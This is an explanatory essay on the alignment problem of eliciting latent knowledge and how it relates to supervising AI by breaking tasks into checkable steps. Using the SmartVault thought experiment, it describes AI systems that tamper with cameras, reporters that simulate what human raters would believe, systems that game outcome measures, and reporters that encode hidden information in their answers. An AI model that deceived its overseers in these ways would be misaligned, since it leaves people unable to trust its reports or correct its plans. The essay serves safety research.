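# Eliciting latent knowledge from AI models, and how it complements breaking tasks into checkable steps

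## What a model works out but does not say, and two responses to it

Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is the problem of getting an AI model to report what it has worked out about the world, even where people can't check the answer. It comes from AI safety research, which studies how to keep AI systems doing what people intend. The worry is that a model can use a fact to produce its output without stating it. Decomposition, another response to this worry, splits a task into subtasks small enough for a person to understand and check, so that less of the model's work is hidden. In 2022, two researchers at Ought, an organisation that builds AI tools for reasoning and research, claimed that progress on decomposition reduces how much ELK has to accomplish.

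### Weights, activations and training

Nearly all of today's leading AI models are neural networks, which are very large calculations that pass numbers through layers of small units. These units are called neurons, after the brain cells that loosely inspired them. Each neuron multiplies each number from the previous layer by a *weight*, adds up the results and applies a simple rule, such as turning a negative total into zero. For example, a neuron with weights 2 and −1 that receives the inputs 3 and 4 outputs 2 × 3 − 4 = 2. If the inputs are 3 and 7, the total is −1, so it outputs 0.

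The weights, which are set during training, were the same both times. The results, 2 and 0, are *activations*, the numbers a network computes internally while it processes an input, and they change with each input. A language model takes in words and produces words, and Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes the activations as the long lists of numbers in the middle.

Nobody writes the weights by hand. Developers choose a *loss*, a single number for how far the model's outputs fall from the desired ones, and let a computer adjust the weights until the loss is low. For a model f with weights θ, and n training examples that each pair an input x with a desired output y, a typical loss is

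L(θ) = (1/n) Σ ℓ(f_θ(xᵢ), yᵢ)

where ℓ measures the error on one example. The usual way to lower it is gradient descent, which repeats one small step a great many times:

θ ← θ − η ∇L(θ)

The gradient ∇L lists how steeply the loss rises as each weight grows. Subtracting a small multiple η of the gradient from the weights therefore moves each weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss.

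The loss is calculated from the model's output and the desired output, with no term for the activations in between. Training shapes those activations only through their effect on the output, so two internal calculations that give the same outputs get the same loss, even if a person could understand only one of them.

Developers ultimately want *generalisation*, which is good performance on inputs that were not in the training data. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that has processed enough 19th-century English romantic poems to recognise new ones and write more in a similar style. But low training loss does not settle how a model will generalise. Suppose the training data contain two examples, in which 0 should give 0 and 2 should give 4. "Double the input" and "square the input" both fit these examples perfectly, but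 on an input of 3 the first rule gives 6 and the second gives 9. Both rules have the same training loss, so the loss cannot show which one the model has learned.

### Reasoning that nobody sees

Why should training on results alone produce anything worth calling reasoning? Mostly because, on many tasks, the way to a low loss runs through facts about the world. Paul Christiano of the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a research group, used the case of a video model in a talk whose abstract Gerlach posted on the Effective Altruism Forum. To predict the next frame, such a model may infer the positions and velocities of the objects in the scene. Picture a ball that rolls behind a box. A model that correctly forecasts when the ball will come out again has to carry something like its position and speed through all the frames in which no pixel shows it. The output is still only pixels. The position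 and speed are *latent knowledge*: information about the world that a model uses internally and need not state in its output. ("Knowledge" in this sense implies nothing about consciousness. The information is in there, and the output depends on it.)

Language models do this too, sometimes on a tiny scale. *Tracing the Thoughts of a Large Language Model*, a LessWrong post by one of the researchers who studied Anthropic's model Claude, describes how Claude answers when asked what to call someone who studies the stars. The answer starts with "An", which is only right if the next word begins with a vowel sound, so the model has to arrive at "astronomer" before it produces the article.

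The same study looked at a sentence about the capital of the state that contains Dallas. VentureBeat's *Anthropic scientists expose how AI actually thinks* reported that an internal pattern representing Texas became active first, and the model then used it to get to "Austin". When the researchers replaced that pattern with the one for California, the model answered "Sacramento". The swap is better evidence that the model relied on this unspoken step than the pattern's activity alone, because a pattern can become active without affecting the answer.

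It is also an easy case, since everyone knows where Dallas is and the researchers could guess what to look for. For most of what a model does, researchers have no such guess to start from. Anthropic acknowledges in *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) that models learn their own strategies during training, that these strategies "arrive inscrutable to us", and that the developers do not understand how models do most of the things they do.

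Leaving "Texas" unsaid is harmless, but a model's unstated knowledge matters when people use the model to choose between plans and judge those plans by how they look. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes a hypothetical model that predicts what cameras and other sensors will show after a given series of actions. A search procedure runs through many possible plans, people rate the predicted footage, and the system carries out a plan whose footage they like. Some plans make things go well, while others tamper with the camera so that the footage looks the same. To predict the footage after tampering, the model must in some way have taken the tampering into account. Information that would change the raters' minds about the plan is therefore somewhere in its activations, but the raters never learn it.

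This can happen even if the model has no intent to deceive anyone, because the search selects whatever footage people rate highly.

### Marking the answer or marking the working

Researchers can train AI models with *outcome-based supervision*, which judges only a system's final results, or *process-based supervision*, which judges its reasoning steps. The textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) illustrates one practical difference with a teacher marking maths homework. If a five-step solution goes wrong at the third step, a bad mark for the whole solution leaves the student to guess where the mistake is, whereas a teacher who reads the working can point to it.

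The other difference appears when the final answer is right. In one problem, a man changes his face mask twice every time he goes out, and he goes out three times a day. The task is to find how many masks he uses every two days. One language model correctly worked out that he uses six masks a day. It then wrote that he "goes out 6 face masks every day", said that a day has two days in it, multiplied six by two, and answered 12. That is correct, so a teacher who looks only at the last line would give full marks.

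That solution comes from a DeepMind experiment described in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022). The paper presents it as a particularly bad example, but also reports how often correct answers came with faulty steps. The researchers trained one version of a model by rewarding correct final answers, and another to imitate complete solutions written by people. The two got nearly the same share of final answers wrong, 23.5% and 22.3%. Human raters then read solutions that had ended in the *correct* answer, and found at least one faulty step in 19.8% of those from the first version and 11.4% of those from the second. The raters often disagreed, so the exact figures are not very reliable, but a gap remained (12.4% against 4.4%) when the researchers added a second model to pick the best of many attempts.

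So supervising the process improved the models' working but hardly improved their answers, at least on primary-school arithmetic. On harder problems it improved the answers too. In *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), OpenAI researchers trained models to score solutions to competition-style maths problems and had each one choose the best of 500 attempts. Models trained on step-by-step feedback chose better than those trained on results, whatever the amount of training data.

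Outcome-based training may look better in maths than it would elsewhere, though, because wrong steps seldom lead to a right number, so rewarding right numbers indirectly rewards good steps. Uesato and colleagues expect the two kinds of feedback to have different effects in other domains, where bad behaviour can be the easiest way to a good score. Their hypothetical example is an assistant rewarded for the total satisfaction its users report. It could get more reward by nudging people towards preferences that are easier to satisfy. If people instead judged each action on its own merits, a later shift in users' tastes would add nothing to the reward for the action that caused it, so training would not push towards such actions.

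One drawback of judging steps is that the judge has to understand them. A computer can improve a chip's layout by measuring its area and power consumption, but judging each design decision takes someone who knows how to lay out chips. According to *Reward Granularity in RLVR* (2026), most reinforcement learning (training by reward) for reasoning tasks still relies solely on rewards for the outcome. The need for such expertise may be part of the reason.

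A pupil's written working doesn't always show how they got the answer. Similarly, Uesato and colleagues warn that the steps a model writes down need not represent its internal reasoning, most of which may happen in its activations.

### Two responses, and Ought's claim

One response is to try to extract the missing information, perhaps by training a model to answer questions about what it has worked out, or by reading the facts directly from its activations. This is the approach of ELK research, and ARC describes its core difficulty as learning how to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's. Interpretability research, which tries to understand what the parts of a network compute, is closely related.

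The other response is to arrange the work so that the model leaves little unsaid. Suppose someone wants to know whether iron supplements would help or hurt them. A single network could take the question and output a verdict. Alternatively, a system could follow a procedure that a careful person would recognise. It would first establish what kind of iron and what benefits the person has in mind, then search for candidate papers and ask whether each one studied similar people, was a randomised trial and had an acceptable risk of bias. It would discard the papers that failed and summarise the rest. A model may still do every subtask, but a person can see each question and answer and object to any of them.

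The iron example comes from Ought's April 2022 post *Supervise Process, not Outcomes*, in which Andreas Stuhlmüller and Jungwon Byun argue for building AI this way. A process-based system, as they define it, requires more than marking each step of one model's written solution. The task must be split up in a way that people can follow, and the supervisor must judge the steps of the reasoning directly. They contrast this with systems that developers optimise end to end, tuning all the parts together for the final result. Giving the parts of such a system sensible labels does not make it process-based. MuZero, which plays Go, chess and shogi at expert level, has one network for representing the situation, one for predicting how it changes and one for evaluating it. But because training adjusts all three together to maximise reward, the part that looks like a model of the world need not contain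 anything a person would recognise as one.

Ought preferred process for two reasons. The first was usefulness. Nobody can wait thirty years to find out whether a policy forecast was right, so such tasks have hardly any outcomes to train on. The second was safety. Measures of success capture whether things *seem* good, and sufficiently capable systems trained on these measures will eventually game them, by compromising the sensors if necessary. A system in which people understand the role of every component might avoid that.

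Stuhlmüller and Byun write that developers are in a better position to know what each component is doing if they can limit the amount of "black-box compute" and "uninterpretable intermediate state". They call this type of progress complementary with Chris Olah's interpretability research and "ELK-style proposals for learning what models know", and they add that "The better we are at decomposition, the less weight rests on these alternatives."

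In their view, neural networks are always outcome-based to some extent, and advancing process-based systems only helps "on the margin". They also expected strong pressure toward outcome-based systems, since a developer who starts with a meaningful decomposition can nearly always improve some overall score by tuning the parts together, after which the parts' labels no longer describe what they do. *Iterated Decomposition* (2023), a later paper from Ought, expects outcome-based training to "eventually crush" process-based training on performance unless there is better infrastructure for supervising process.

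The sentence is less precise than it looks. "Complementary" suggests that the two methods do different jobs, while "alternatives" suggests that they can do the same one, and "less weight" could mean a little less or nearly none. The iron example makes the difference concrete. When a model reports that a trial's risk of bias is acceptable, we can read the question and the answer, but the step between them is still a pass through a neural network. That step may be too small to involve anything important that the answer leaves out, or the network's activations may contain a fact that would have changed the verdict. It is therefore unclear how much elicitation can add when decomposition is done well.

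## The problem of eliciting latent knowledge

How much elicitation can add depends on what it has to achieve. Christiano and colleagues explain this using an imaginary building called the SmartVault, which protects a diamond from thieves with a vast number of sensors and actuators (moving parts such as locks and traps). The owner can watch the room through a camera but doesn't know how to operate the actuators, so an AI system operates them.

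That system is a planner of the kind described earlier, which searches for actions whose predicted footage people rate highly. One model, the *predictor*, takes the camera footage so far and a possible sequence of actions, and predicts the video the camera will record next. Another model learns to predict people's ratings, and the search uses those predicted ratings.

People judge only the video, so they don't have to understand thousands of actuator movements, which no person could follow. They can easily see whether the video ends with the diamond on its pedestal, but tampering can produce the same video. In Scott Alexander's plain-language account, *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* (2022), a thief tapes a photo of the diamond over the camera lens. The thief doesn't have to outwit the vault's AI, because the AI gets the same good rating for letting the trick succeed as for stopping the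 thief. The AI's own search might also find a similar trick with no thief involved.

Christiano and colleagues think installing more cameras is sensible but don't want to rely on it, because a sophisticated enough plan might fool every sensor. The owner would have to keep adding sensors to protect the diamond from the security system itself. The owner could also refuse to use any AI that picks plans people can't understand, but if such systems work very well, somebody will probably build them anyway.

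The raters would rather ask the model, "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" If they got an honest "no", they could reject the plan without finding out how the trick worked.

### Two reporters with the same marks

A component called the *reporter* answers such questions. It is a second output branch on the predictor's network, so it can use whatever the predictor has already computed. The obvious way to train it is to start with easy cases, where a weak AI runs the vault and any tampering is clumsy enough for people to spot. People answer questions about what happened, and the reporter learns to give the same answers. The hope is that it will still answer honestly in cases that people can't judge.

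Two very different reporters would do well in this training. To describe them, Christiano and colleagues suppose that the predictor and the human raters each reason with a *Bayes net*, a network in which arrows show which variables depend directly on which others, and probabilities describe how. Given the start of the video and the actions, the predictor calculates the probability of each value of every other variable, including what the camera will show next. Real neural networks are messier, but a training method that is supposed to work for any predictor has to work for this one.

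The *direct translator* answers from what the predictor has inferred about the world. Suppose the predictor's variables record what is at each point in space, while a person thinks of the diamond as "inside the vault", "in a robber's pack" or "out of the country". The translator finds the points that contain the diamond and answers with the person's description that matches their location.

The *human simulator* takes only the video and the actions from the predictor, works out what a person who saw them would believe, and answers with that. When a photo covers the lens, it answers that the diamond is safe.

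Suppose, using invented numbers, that the predictor always has the facts right, that people can judge 1,000 training cases, and that the reporters then face 100 new cases. Ten of the new cases are thefts that no person could detect from the video.

| | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 training cases, every label correct | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| The same cases, with 5 labels that repeat mistakes people predictably make | 995 | 1,000 |
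| 100 new cases, marked against the truth | 100 | 90 |

With perfect labels, both reporters have the same loss, so the training data doesn't favour either one. With five mistaken labels, training favours the simulator, because it reproduces the mistakes while the translator is penalised for answering those examples correctly.

The simulator gains only from mistakes it can predict. If a rater hits the wrong key by accident, nothing in the case shows that the label will be wrong, so the simulator loses that mark too. For this reason, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, separate learnable mistakes from noisy ones. They prove that if the evaluator (whoever or whatever marks the answers) makes learnable mistakes during training, then every agent that is optimal by those marks under all conditions gives the evaluator's answers rather than honest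 ones.

They also prove a result for an evaluator who makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere. Any training method that does not distinguish between agents that do equally well in training may then produce one that simulates the evaluator. Their example is a model that learns from an engineer's labels to judge whether computer code is correct. Even if every label is right, the model may have learned to predict what the engineer would say, which differs from the truth when the code contains bugs too subtle for the engineer to find.

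The title of their paper goes further than this theorem. The theorem shows that such training may go wrong, but it gives no estimate of how often, and it doesn't cover methods that give some reason to prefer one of two equally successful agents. Christiano and colleagues put most of their effort into such methods. They set labelling mistakes aside because careful work could make them very rare. If 10,000 examples are enough to train the translator, an error rate well below one in 10,000 is tolerable. They also expect a method that reliably picks the translator on perfect data to still pick it if the data has a few errors.

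### Why a planner makes rare errors common

A score of 90 out of 100 could still be disastrous, because the vault searches for plans that people will approve of, including any that fool them, rather than choosing plans at random.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an exceptionally good robber is on the way and the search considers 10,000 plans. In 9,950 of them, the diamond visibly disappears. In 5, the vault stops the robber, and in the remaining 45, the diamond is gone but the video looks fine. The human simulator is right about 9,955 of the plans, or more than 99.5%. But 45 of the 50 plans it approves lose the diamond, so if the vault carries out one of them, the owner has a 90% chance of losing it.

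The Alignment Research Center's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* explains the same effect with prime numbers, which are divisible only by themselves and 1. The Fermat test checks whether a number n is prime by picking a smaller number a and calculating the remainder when aⁿ is divided by n. If the remainder is a, n passes. Every prime passes, and nearly all other numbers fail for most choices of a. The exceptions are the Carmichael numbers, which pass for every a even though they aren't prime. The smallest is 561 (3 × 11 × 17).

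There are 78,498 primes below one million and only 43 Carmichael numbers, so anyone who repeats the test on randomly chosen numbers will hardly ever see a false pass. But suppose someone asks a computer for a number greater than 3 that passes for every a and is divisible by 3. No prime greater than 3 is divisible by 3, so every number the computer finds will be a Carmichael number, starting with 561.

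The extra condition removed all the genuine ways to pass. Similarly, a very good robber leaves few plans that really protect the diamond in the vault. Tampering then becomes the easiest way to get an approved video, even if it was rare among the plans that people saw in training.

### What counts as a solution

In the formal statement of the problem, developers start with an ordinary model M and a way of training it to reach a low loss L. M could be the vault's predictor, but it could equally be any other model that has picked up some knowledge in order to do well. To solve ELK, they must supply a modified model M⁺ that does the same job and can also answer a question Q in ordinary language. They must also supply a way to train it that takes a similar amount of computation. The trained model has to meet three conditions:

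1. M⁺ runs in similar time to M.
2. When nobody asks a question, L(M⁺) is similar to L(M).
3. When someone asks Q, M⁺ gives an answer A that it does not unambiguously "know" to be worse than some other answer A′.

The first two conditions make the solution competitive, meaning that a model with it costs little more and performs little worse than one without it. Without these conditions, developers could "solve" ELK with a predictor simple enough for people to check everything it did, and a rival with a better predictor would ignore their solution. The third condition doesn't require the answer to be true. If the predictor has no information about where the diamond is, an honest reporter can't locate it either.

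The problem depends heavily on what "know" means. Christiano and colleagues have no definition, but they list features that together would strongly suggest a model knew the correct answer and gave a wrong one. Suppose a thief hangs a printed screen in front of the camera and takes the diamond. The predictor correctly forecasts the picture on the screen, including a slight ripple that the raters attribute to a camera fault, but the reporter answers that the diamond is on its pedestal.

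Several conditions must hold for us to say that the model knew better. Whether the diamond is there is a question about a definite thing in the world, "yes" and "no" are very different answers to it, and the diamond's presence or absence has visible effects that people roughly understand. The model must also understand how people use the words well enough to answer correctly in cases people can check. Inside the model, the diamond's whereabouts must matter to the forecasts, and some feature of the computation must reliably vary with where the diamond is and be part of the reason the forecasts are good. Finally, this must hold in the case at hand as well as in general. It does here, because the forecast of a ripple is good only if the screen is up, and would have been worse if the diamond had simply stayed in view.

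An example that meets all these conditions is a clear failure. Christiano and colleagues don't claim that a model must meet them all to know something, and they don't know how to check whether an arbitrary network meets them.

### Narrow elicitation

They also limit which questions the reporter has to answer. *Narrow elicitation* covers questions that people already understand, in cases where the right answer would be obvious to someone who could see what was going on. The reporter doesn't have to teach anyone new concepts or settle borderline cases.

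Their example of a chair shows where the limit is. Suppose a model describes the world as constantly changing physical fields, with nothing that stays the same over time. If someone asks it, "Is this the same chair I was sitting on a minute ago?", it should normally answer yes, because for a person, "it's the same chair" explains why the chair at 7:06 looks like the one at 7:05.

Now suppose that at 7:05 someone secretly replaced the chair with an identical-looking one. The new chair looks the same because somebody chose a good match, so it would be plainly wrong to answer that it is the same chair and looks the same because nothing has happened to it. That answer would be just as wrong if the person had replaced the chair one tiny piece at a time, even though philosophers could then argue about whether it was still the "same" chair. The reporter doesn't have to settle that argument. It only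 has to distinguish the ordinary explanation for what people see from all the others. If the ordinary explanation is false, the reporter can answer "Something beyond your understanding happened" without describing the true one.

By contrast, if an AI assembles a strawberry from scratch, narrow elicitation doesn't have to settle whether the result is really a strawberry, because people have no clear view about which arrangements of atoms count as one. But the reporter must not claim that the result grew on a plant, because people have a clear idea of what that means.

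Christiano and colleagues think there is a good chance that such modest answers would be enough to use powerful AI safely. People can put off the hard questions about what they want if an AI can keep them safe while they grow wiser. If it becomes unclear whether people are alive and healthy, something has already gone wrong.

This leaves at least one serious gap, as they recognise. Suppose a brilliant marketer picks a ten-second advert so well that a person who watches it decides, five years later, to devote their life to making paperclips. Nothing happens on any single day that the person would object to, so a narrow reporter has nothing to flag. The remedy they tentatively propose is to compare the many adverts the person might have watched. If nearly all of them lead to a future without the paperclip obsession, the advert that leads to the obsession is suspicious. But turning this into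 a workable method would take much more research, and they aren't sure it is possible.

### Building, breaking and the worst case

Christiano and colleagues look for a solution by playing a game. A "builder" proposes a training method, and a "breaker" describes a situation in which it might fail. The builder says which reporter the method should produce in that situation, and the breaker describes a bad reporter that it might produce instead. The builder can object that the breaker's story is inconsistent, or that training would find the good reporter. If these objections fail, the builder must propose a new method.

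The argument about the two reporters was one round of this game. The builder proposed training on easy cases, hoping to get a direct translator, and the breaker replied with the human simulator. In later rounds the builder tries better training data, human labellers with AI assistants, and penalties meant to disfavor the simulator, but none of these fully succeeds.

The breaker needs only one coherent story of how a proposal could fail. *Builder/Breaker for Deconfusion* points out that under these rules any counterexample counts, however improbable. Christiano takes the same approach in his earlier post *My research methodology*, where he looks for competitive methods that leave no plausible story in which the AI strategically deceives people and resists correction. He acknowledges that this is a much higher bar than usual. Most techniques depend on facts about what neural networks tend to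 learn, and he wants one that works whatever those facts turn out to be.

One reason to accept such a bar is that a method that works on human-level AI might fail soon afterwards, leaving too little time to find another. Another is that a researcher can test many ideas on paper in the time it takes to run a single experiment. However, a method's failure in this game is weak evidence about what would happen in practice. Reporters trained on easy questions may turn out to answer hard ones honestly. Christiano and colleagues take this possibility seriously, and the builder-breaker argument does not rule it out.

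In 2021 Christiano estimated perhaps a 50% chance that a worst-case solution exists and a 25% chance of major progress within a year. The problem is still open. The Alignment Research Center's more recent post, *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, describes distinguishing "make the world good" from "make the user think the world is good" as "a real technical problem".

### When the concepts don't line up

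The counterexample that Christiano and colleagues found hardest to get around is *ontology mismatch*, in which the model's internal concepts do not line up with human concepts. (An ontology, in this sense, is the set of concepts that a person or model uses to describe the world.)

The Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to three rules, provides a precise example. A *glider* is a pattern of five live cells that travels diagonally across the grid. In the example, people live in this world and can't see individual cells, only total counts of live cells over large areas. They might come to know gliders as objects of size 5 that move diagonally, and never learn what they are made of. A predictor might instead keep track of every cell and have no concept of an object.

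When these people ask whether there is a glider at a certain place, the direct translator looks for the five-cell pattern there. The human simulator works out the counts the people would see and what they would conclude from them. The people's concepts don't match the model's, but we can say exactly what a good translation would be.

Christiano and colleagues expect real mismatches to be less neat. An AI might predict society using principles about how ideas spread, without reference to any individual's beliefs or wishes. They worry most about models whose internal concepts are useful but messy and have no names in our language, rather than being simply more detailed or more general than ours. They admit that they cannot say precisely how to translate such concepts, or even why we should expect a translation to exist.

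Mismatch also weakens the most natural argument for optimism, which is that training should find the translator first because the predictor has already worked out the answer and the translator only has to look it up. If the answer is spread over billions of unfamiliar variables, looking it up could be more complicated than imitating a person. Christiano and colleagues were very unsure how much of the remaining difficulty mismatch accounts for, giving a range of 5% to 50%.

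### Whether the model really knows

Christiano and colleagues argue that they can work on the problem without defining "knowledge" yet. In the failures they have found so far, the model predicts the consequences of a theft while the reporter denies that there was one, which is clearly wrong even without a definition. They say it will be major progress when a method is good enough that people argue over whether the model "really knew". Until somebody solves the problem, they expect human judgment to decide such cases, which they call unsatisfying.

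This is a reasonable way to reject bad methods, but it is much less useful for approving good ones, because whether people find a clear failure depends on how hard they look and what they can recognise.

Friedl and colleagues have since supplied part of the missing definition. They represent what an agent believes as a model of causes and effects, which gives a probability P_A to each possible value of a variable Y, such as whether the diamond is there. An answer y is *honest* if, given what the agent has observed,

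P_A(Y = y | observations) ≥ P_A(Y = ŷ | observations) for every possible value ŷ.

An honest answer is the agent's own best guess, while a *truthful* answer is one that is right. A football referee who relies on linesmen who are right 99% of the time, and repeats a call that happens to be wrong, is honest but not truthful. So is a referee who overrules a correct call because he wrongly believes that the linesmen have taken bribes. Elicitation by itself can only get the agent's best guess, even when that guess is mistaken. Friedl and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, honesty and truthfulness coincide for an agent that is capable enough and has enough information.

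But their definition assumes that the agent and the developers divide the world into the same variables and share a language for them, so it leaves out ontology mismatch. They note that this mismatch may make ELK hard even to define, since it isn't clear what an honest answer would be if the question refers to nothing in the agent's model of the world.

A LessWrong post called *core assumptions of elk* argues that ELK allows the predictor to be as alien as you like, yet assumes that "diamond" is a natural concept for it, useful for roughly the same reasons as it is to us. Two methods can track the same thing but be useful for different reasons. Following the footballer Lionel Messi with a hidden GPS device is useful because people move continuously from one place to the next, while following him through news on the internet is useful because it tells you when the next tournament is. If a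 predictor tracks the diamond in a way that has little in common with ours, the post argues, there may be no natural way to define a direct translator, and ELK is unsolvable.

"Unsolvable" is probably too strong, because the Game of Life example has a clear translation even though the predictor never uses the concept of a glider. But the post is right that the criteria for knowledge already assume some overlap, since they require a feature inside the model that reliably correlates with the diamond's location. If a predictor has no such feature, by these criteria it doesn't know that the diamond is gone, and a reporter that gives the wrong answer hasn't hidden anything.

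ARC takes that possibility seriously. Someone who has only the Fermat test may have no practical way to tell a very large Carmichael number from a prime, and mathematicians were in roughly this position until better tests arrived in the 1970s. Similarly, a predictor might forecast the camera's output after tampering even though nothing in its computation distinguishes tampering from success. The predictor would in some sense not know the difference, and no method of training a reporter could extract the answer from it. The reporter would then meet the third condition of the formal statement even though the diamond had been stolen. ARC warns against concluding that this is not a failure, at least while "knowledge" is such a vague concept, because a planner that used the predictor could still choose disastrous actions.

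## Training a model to report what it knows

Training a reporter on easy questions may be enough, but the human simulator does just as well on them as the translator. To avoid relying on luck, a builder has to find training cases on which the two reporters differ, or change the training so that it favors the translator in some other way. Christiano and colleagues try both approaches.

### Labels from the person who planned the trick

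People usually can't label cases where the footage fools them, but the person who set up the trick can. A trusted operator could run the vault by hand, try to fool other people watching the video, and then answer the training questions.

Suppose the camera's software has a hundred flaws that a person could find by searching. The operator thinks of flaws 7, 9 and 42 and builds a plan around flaw 9. An observer who studies the footage and the actions thinks of flaws 12, 17 and 90, sees no sign that anyone used them, and concludes that nobody tampered with the camera. A reporter that imitates the observer gives the wrong answer, while the direct translator gives the right one, so training now favours the direct translator.

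The breaker replies with a better simulator, which imitates a thorough observer who checks all hundred flaws. The operator's plan came from ideas that people can have, so this observer will recognise it. The translator does no better than the simulator in the hardest training cases either, because the simulator can detect any flaw the predictor has detected, and the translator can't report one the predictor has missed.

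The two reporters give different answers only after training, when the vault's AI finds an attack that no person would have thought of. For example, a harmless-looking series of operations might corrupt the camera's memory through a physical effect in transistors that people don't understand. The translator reports the tampering, but even a perfectly thorough observer would miss it. AI assistants could teach the operator more physics, but the breaker can then propose a reporter that simulates the better-informed operator.

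### Adding a penalty to the loss

The builder's other option is to look at how the reporter arrives at its answers. A *regulariser* is an extra term in the loss that penalises some feature of a model other than its mistakes. For a reporter with weights θ, the loss becomes

L(θ) = E(θ) + λ R(θ)

where E is the average error of the answers, R measures the unwanted feature, and λ sets how much that feature counts. The sample code that Christiano and colleagues provide uses λ = 0.1.

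Suppose R is 3 for the translator and 5 for the simulator. With perfect labels, neither reporter makes any errors, so their losses are 0.3 and 0.5 and training favours the translator. If five of 1,000 labels repeated predictable human mistakes, training would still favour the translator, because its loss would rise only to 0.305, counting one point per wrong answer averaged over all the labels. The hard part is finding an R that is lower for the translator whatever the predictor is like.

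One candidate is complexity, which a developer could measure by adding up the squares of the reporter's weights. The simulator has to contain a model of how people reason about the world, while the translator needs only a rule for finding each human concept in the predictor. But the translator's rules can get longer as the predictor gets bigger, even though the simulator stays the same size. In the Game of Life example, people might know a moving object only by its size and direction. If the object has a million cells, the translator has to store the whole pattern, while the simulator has to store only what people know about it.

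Penalising computation time has a similar problem, since checking a million cells takes longer than checking five. But this penalty is more promising, because even to answer one question, the simulator has to work out everything a person would infer, which can be extremely hard. The translator can reuse inferences that the predictor has already made, and this saving may grow as the predictor does. The breaker therefore has to assume that the training cases are fairly easy to think through in human terms. Making them harder doesn't necessarily help the builder, because a very hard case, such as an encrypted message, may be too hard for both reporters. Christiano and colleagues thought that a well-chosen set of cases might still give the translator a big enough advantage, but they left the question open.

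Another penalty exploits the order in which the predictor works things out. The predictor has to establish where the diamond is before it can work out what the camera will show, so an honest reporter shouldn't need the predicted video, which comes last. The builder therefore penalizes the reporter for all the computation behind the activations it reads, and for its own computation too. Without the second penalty, the reporter could avoid the first by reading the raw inputs and redoing the predictor's work. Suppose a robber steals the diamond behind a fake screen that rips an hour later. The translator can report that the diamond is gone as soon as the predictor has inferred the theft. The simulator can't answer until the predictor has also inferred the rip, because the rip affects what people will believe.

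The breaker responds by changing the robber's plan. The robber now rigs the camera to always show the diamond, then steals the diamond only if nobody can find out. Once the predictor has inferred the rigging, it is clear that people will think the diamond is safe, but still uncertain whether it will be stolen. A reporter can save time by answering "yes" as soon as it establishes either that the diamond will be safe or that people will think so. If this shortcut ever saves computation on the training cases, training may produce a reporter that uses it.

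A direct translator is also largely specific to one predictor. It might detect the diamond by testing whether the predictor's 38th and 187th variables are equal, which gives nonsense if another predictor uses those variables for something else. The simulator reads only the videos and the actions, so it works with many more predictors. This suggests penalising a reporter by the logarithm of the number of predictors it works with. However, a simulator can avoid the penalty by comparing a few details of the predictor with a stored description and answering nonsense unless they match, so that it works with only one predictor. The stored description adds little complexity if the predictor is a physics simulation with a vast number of atoms and a few simple laws.

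The most complicated of these penalties compares a reporter's answers across many inputs. In one example, a robber will steal the diamond unless the vault stops them, and some of the vault's plans repeatedly access one location in the computer's memory. The predictor has learned that this access leads to camera tampering 49% of the time. People can see the memory access but don't understand its significance, so they expect tampering only 1% of the time. The vault does protect the diamond in another 1% of cases.

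Under these plans, the diamond looks safe on video about half the time. The simulator explains each such video as a person would. Real protection and tampering seem equally likely, and either one is enough to explain the picture, so it hardly ever infers both. Over many plans, the two reporters give different patterns of answers:

| | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|
| Someone tampered with the camera | 49% | 25% |
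| The vault protected the diamond | 1% | 25% |
| Both | about 0.5% | under 1% |
| Both, if the two were unrelated | about 0.5% | about 6% |

In the simulator's answers, tampering and protection appear together far less often than they would by chance. People can penalise this pattern without knowing what happened in any single case.

To defeat this penalty, the breaker describes a reporter that starts from the simulator's answers and adjusts them until the suspicious patterns disappear. Adjusting them in the right direction requires finding where people's expectations are wrong. Running a huge predictor many times to find these errors would be slow, but a model only twice the size of a person's picture of the world might reveal the same errors with little computation. Christiano and colleagues call their argument "very far from watertight" and think it quite possible that some consistency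 check would give the translator a large advantage.

All these counterexamples need a predictor so big or unfamiliar that translating it takes more work than imitating a person. If real predictors use concepts close to ours, some of the penalties may well pick out the translator. In practice, Christiano and colleagues would use several penalties on many reporters at once.

### The 2022 prize

In early 2022 the Alignment Research Center (ARC) offered prizes for new proposals for eliciting latent knowledge (ELK). According to its *ELK prize results*, ARC received 197 proposals and awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honorable mentions of $1,000, for a total of $274,000. A proposal could win by overcoming every counterexample ARC had listed so far, which is much less than solving ELK. ARC found a new counterexample for each of the main winning ideas.

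The most common winning idea was to reward a reporter for being useful to another AI. The builder trains a second model on some task, such as guessing the predictor's activations, lets it see the reporter's answers, and rewards the reporter if those answers help. A translator's answers depend on what really happened, so they should carry more information than a simulator's.

But a reporter can be informative without being honest, by using its answers as a code. It could pass on information through its choice of words, or through its answers to questions on which people have no firm opinion. Some proposals dealt with simple codes by allowing only a few answers and checking that they were consistent. The reporter still has some freedom, especially in the cases that matter most. If the footage fits both "there was tampering" and "there wasn't", the reporter can choose between them according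 to the code. The Alignment Research Center gave these proposals prizes because it considered it a substantial extra assumption that a reporter could do this with little computation.

Other winners proposed training a series of reporters R₁, R₂, …, R_N for increasingly complex predictors M₁, M₂, …, M_N. For a simple enough predictor, direct translation may be the easiest way to answer, so R₁ should be honest. Training then penalises the difference between each reporter and the next, in the hope that slightly updating a translator will always be easier than switching to simulating people. Many machine-learning researchers similarly hope that a system that learns honesty early in training will keep it.

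This fails if the predictor acquires a new way of making predictions. For example, a predictor for the Game of Life might follow gliders at first, then also start tracking individual cells and average the two forecasts. Even if the cell-based forecast initially counts for only 1% of the average, the translator needs a whole new set of rules to interpret it. Adding a human simulator for that part may be simpler. The reporter would then translate some of the predictor's knowledge honestly and simulate a person for the rest.

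ARC also discussed a family of proposals that was not among the main prize winners. These would train a reporter on the judgments of increasingly careful evaluators, H(1), H(2) and so on up to H(N), in the hope that it extrapolates to the truth. The reporter might instead learn to imitate some H(M) who is more careful than any evaluator in the training data but can still be fooled by some tampering.

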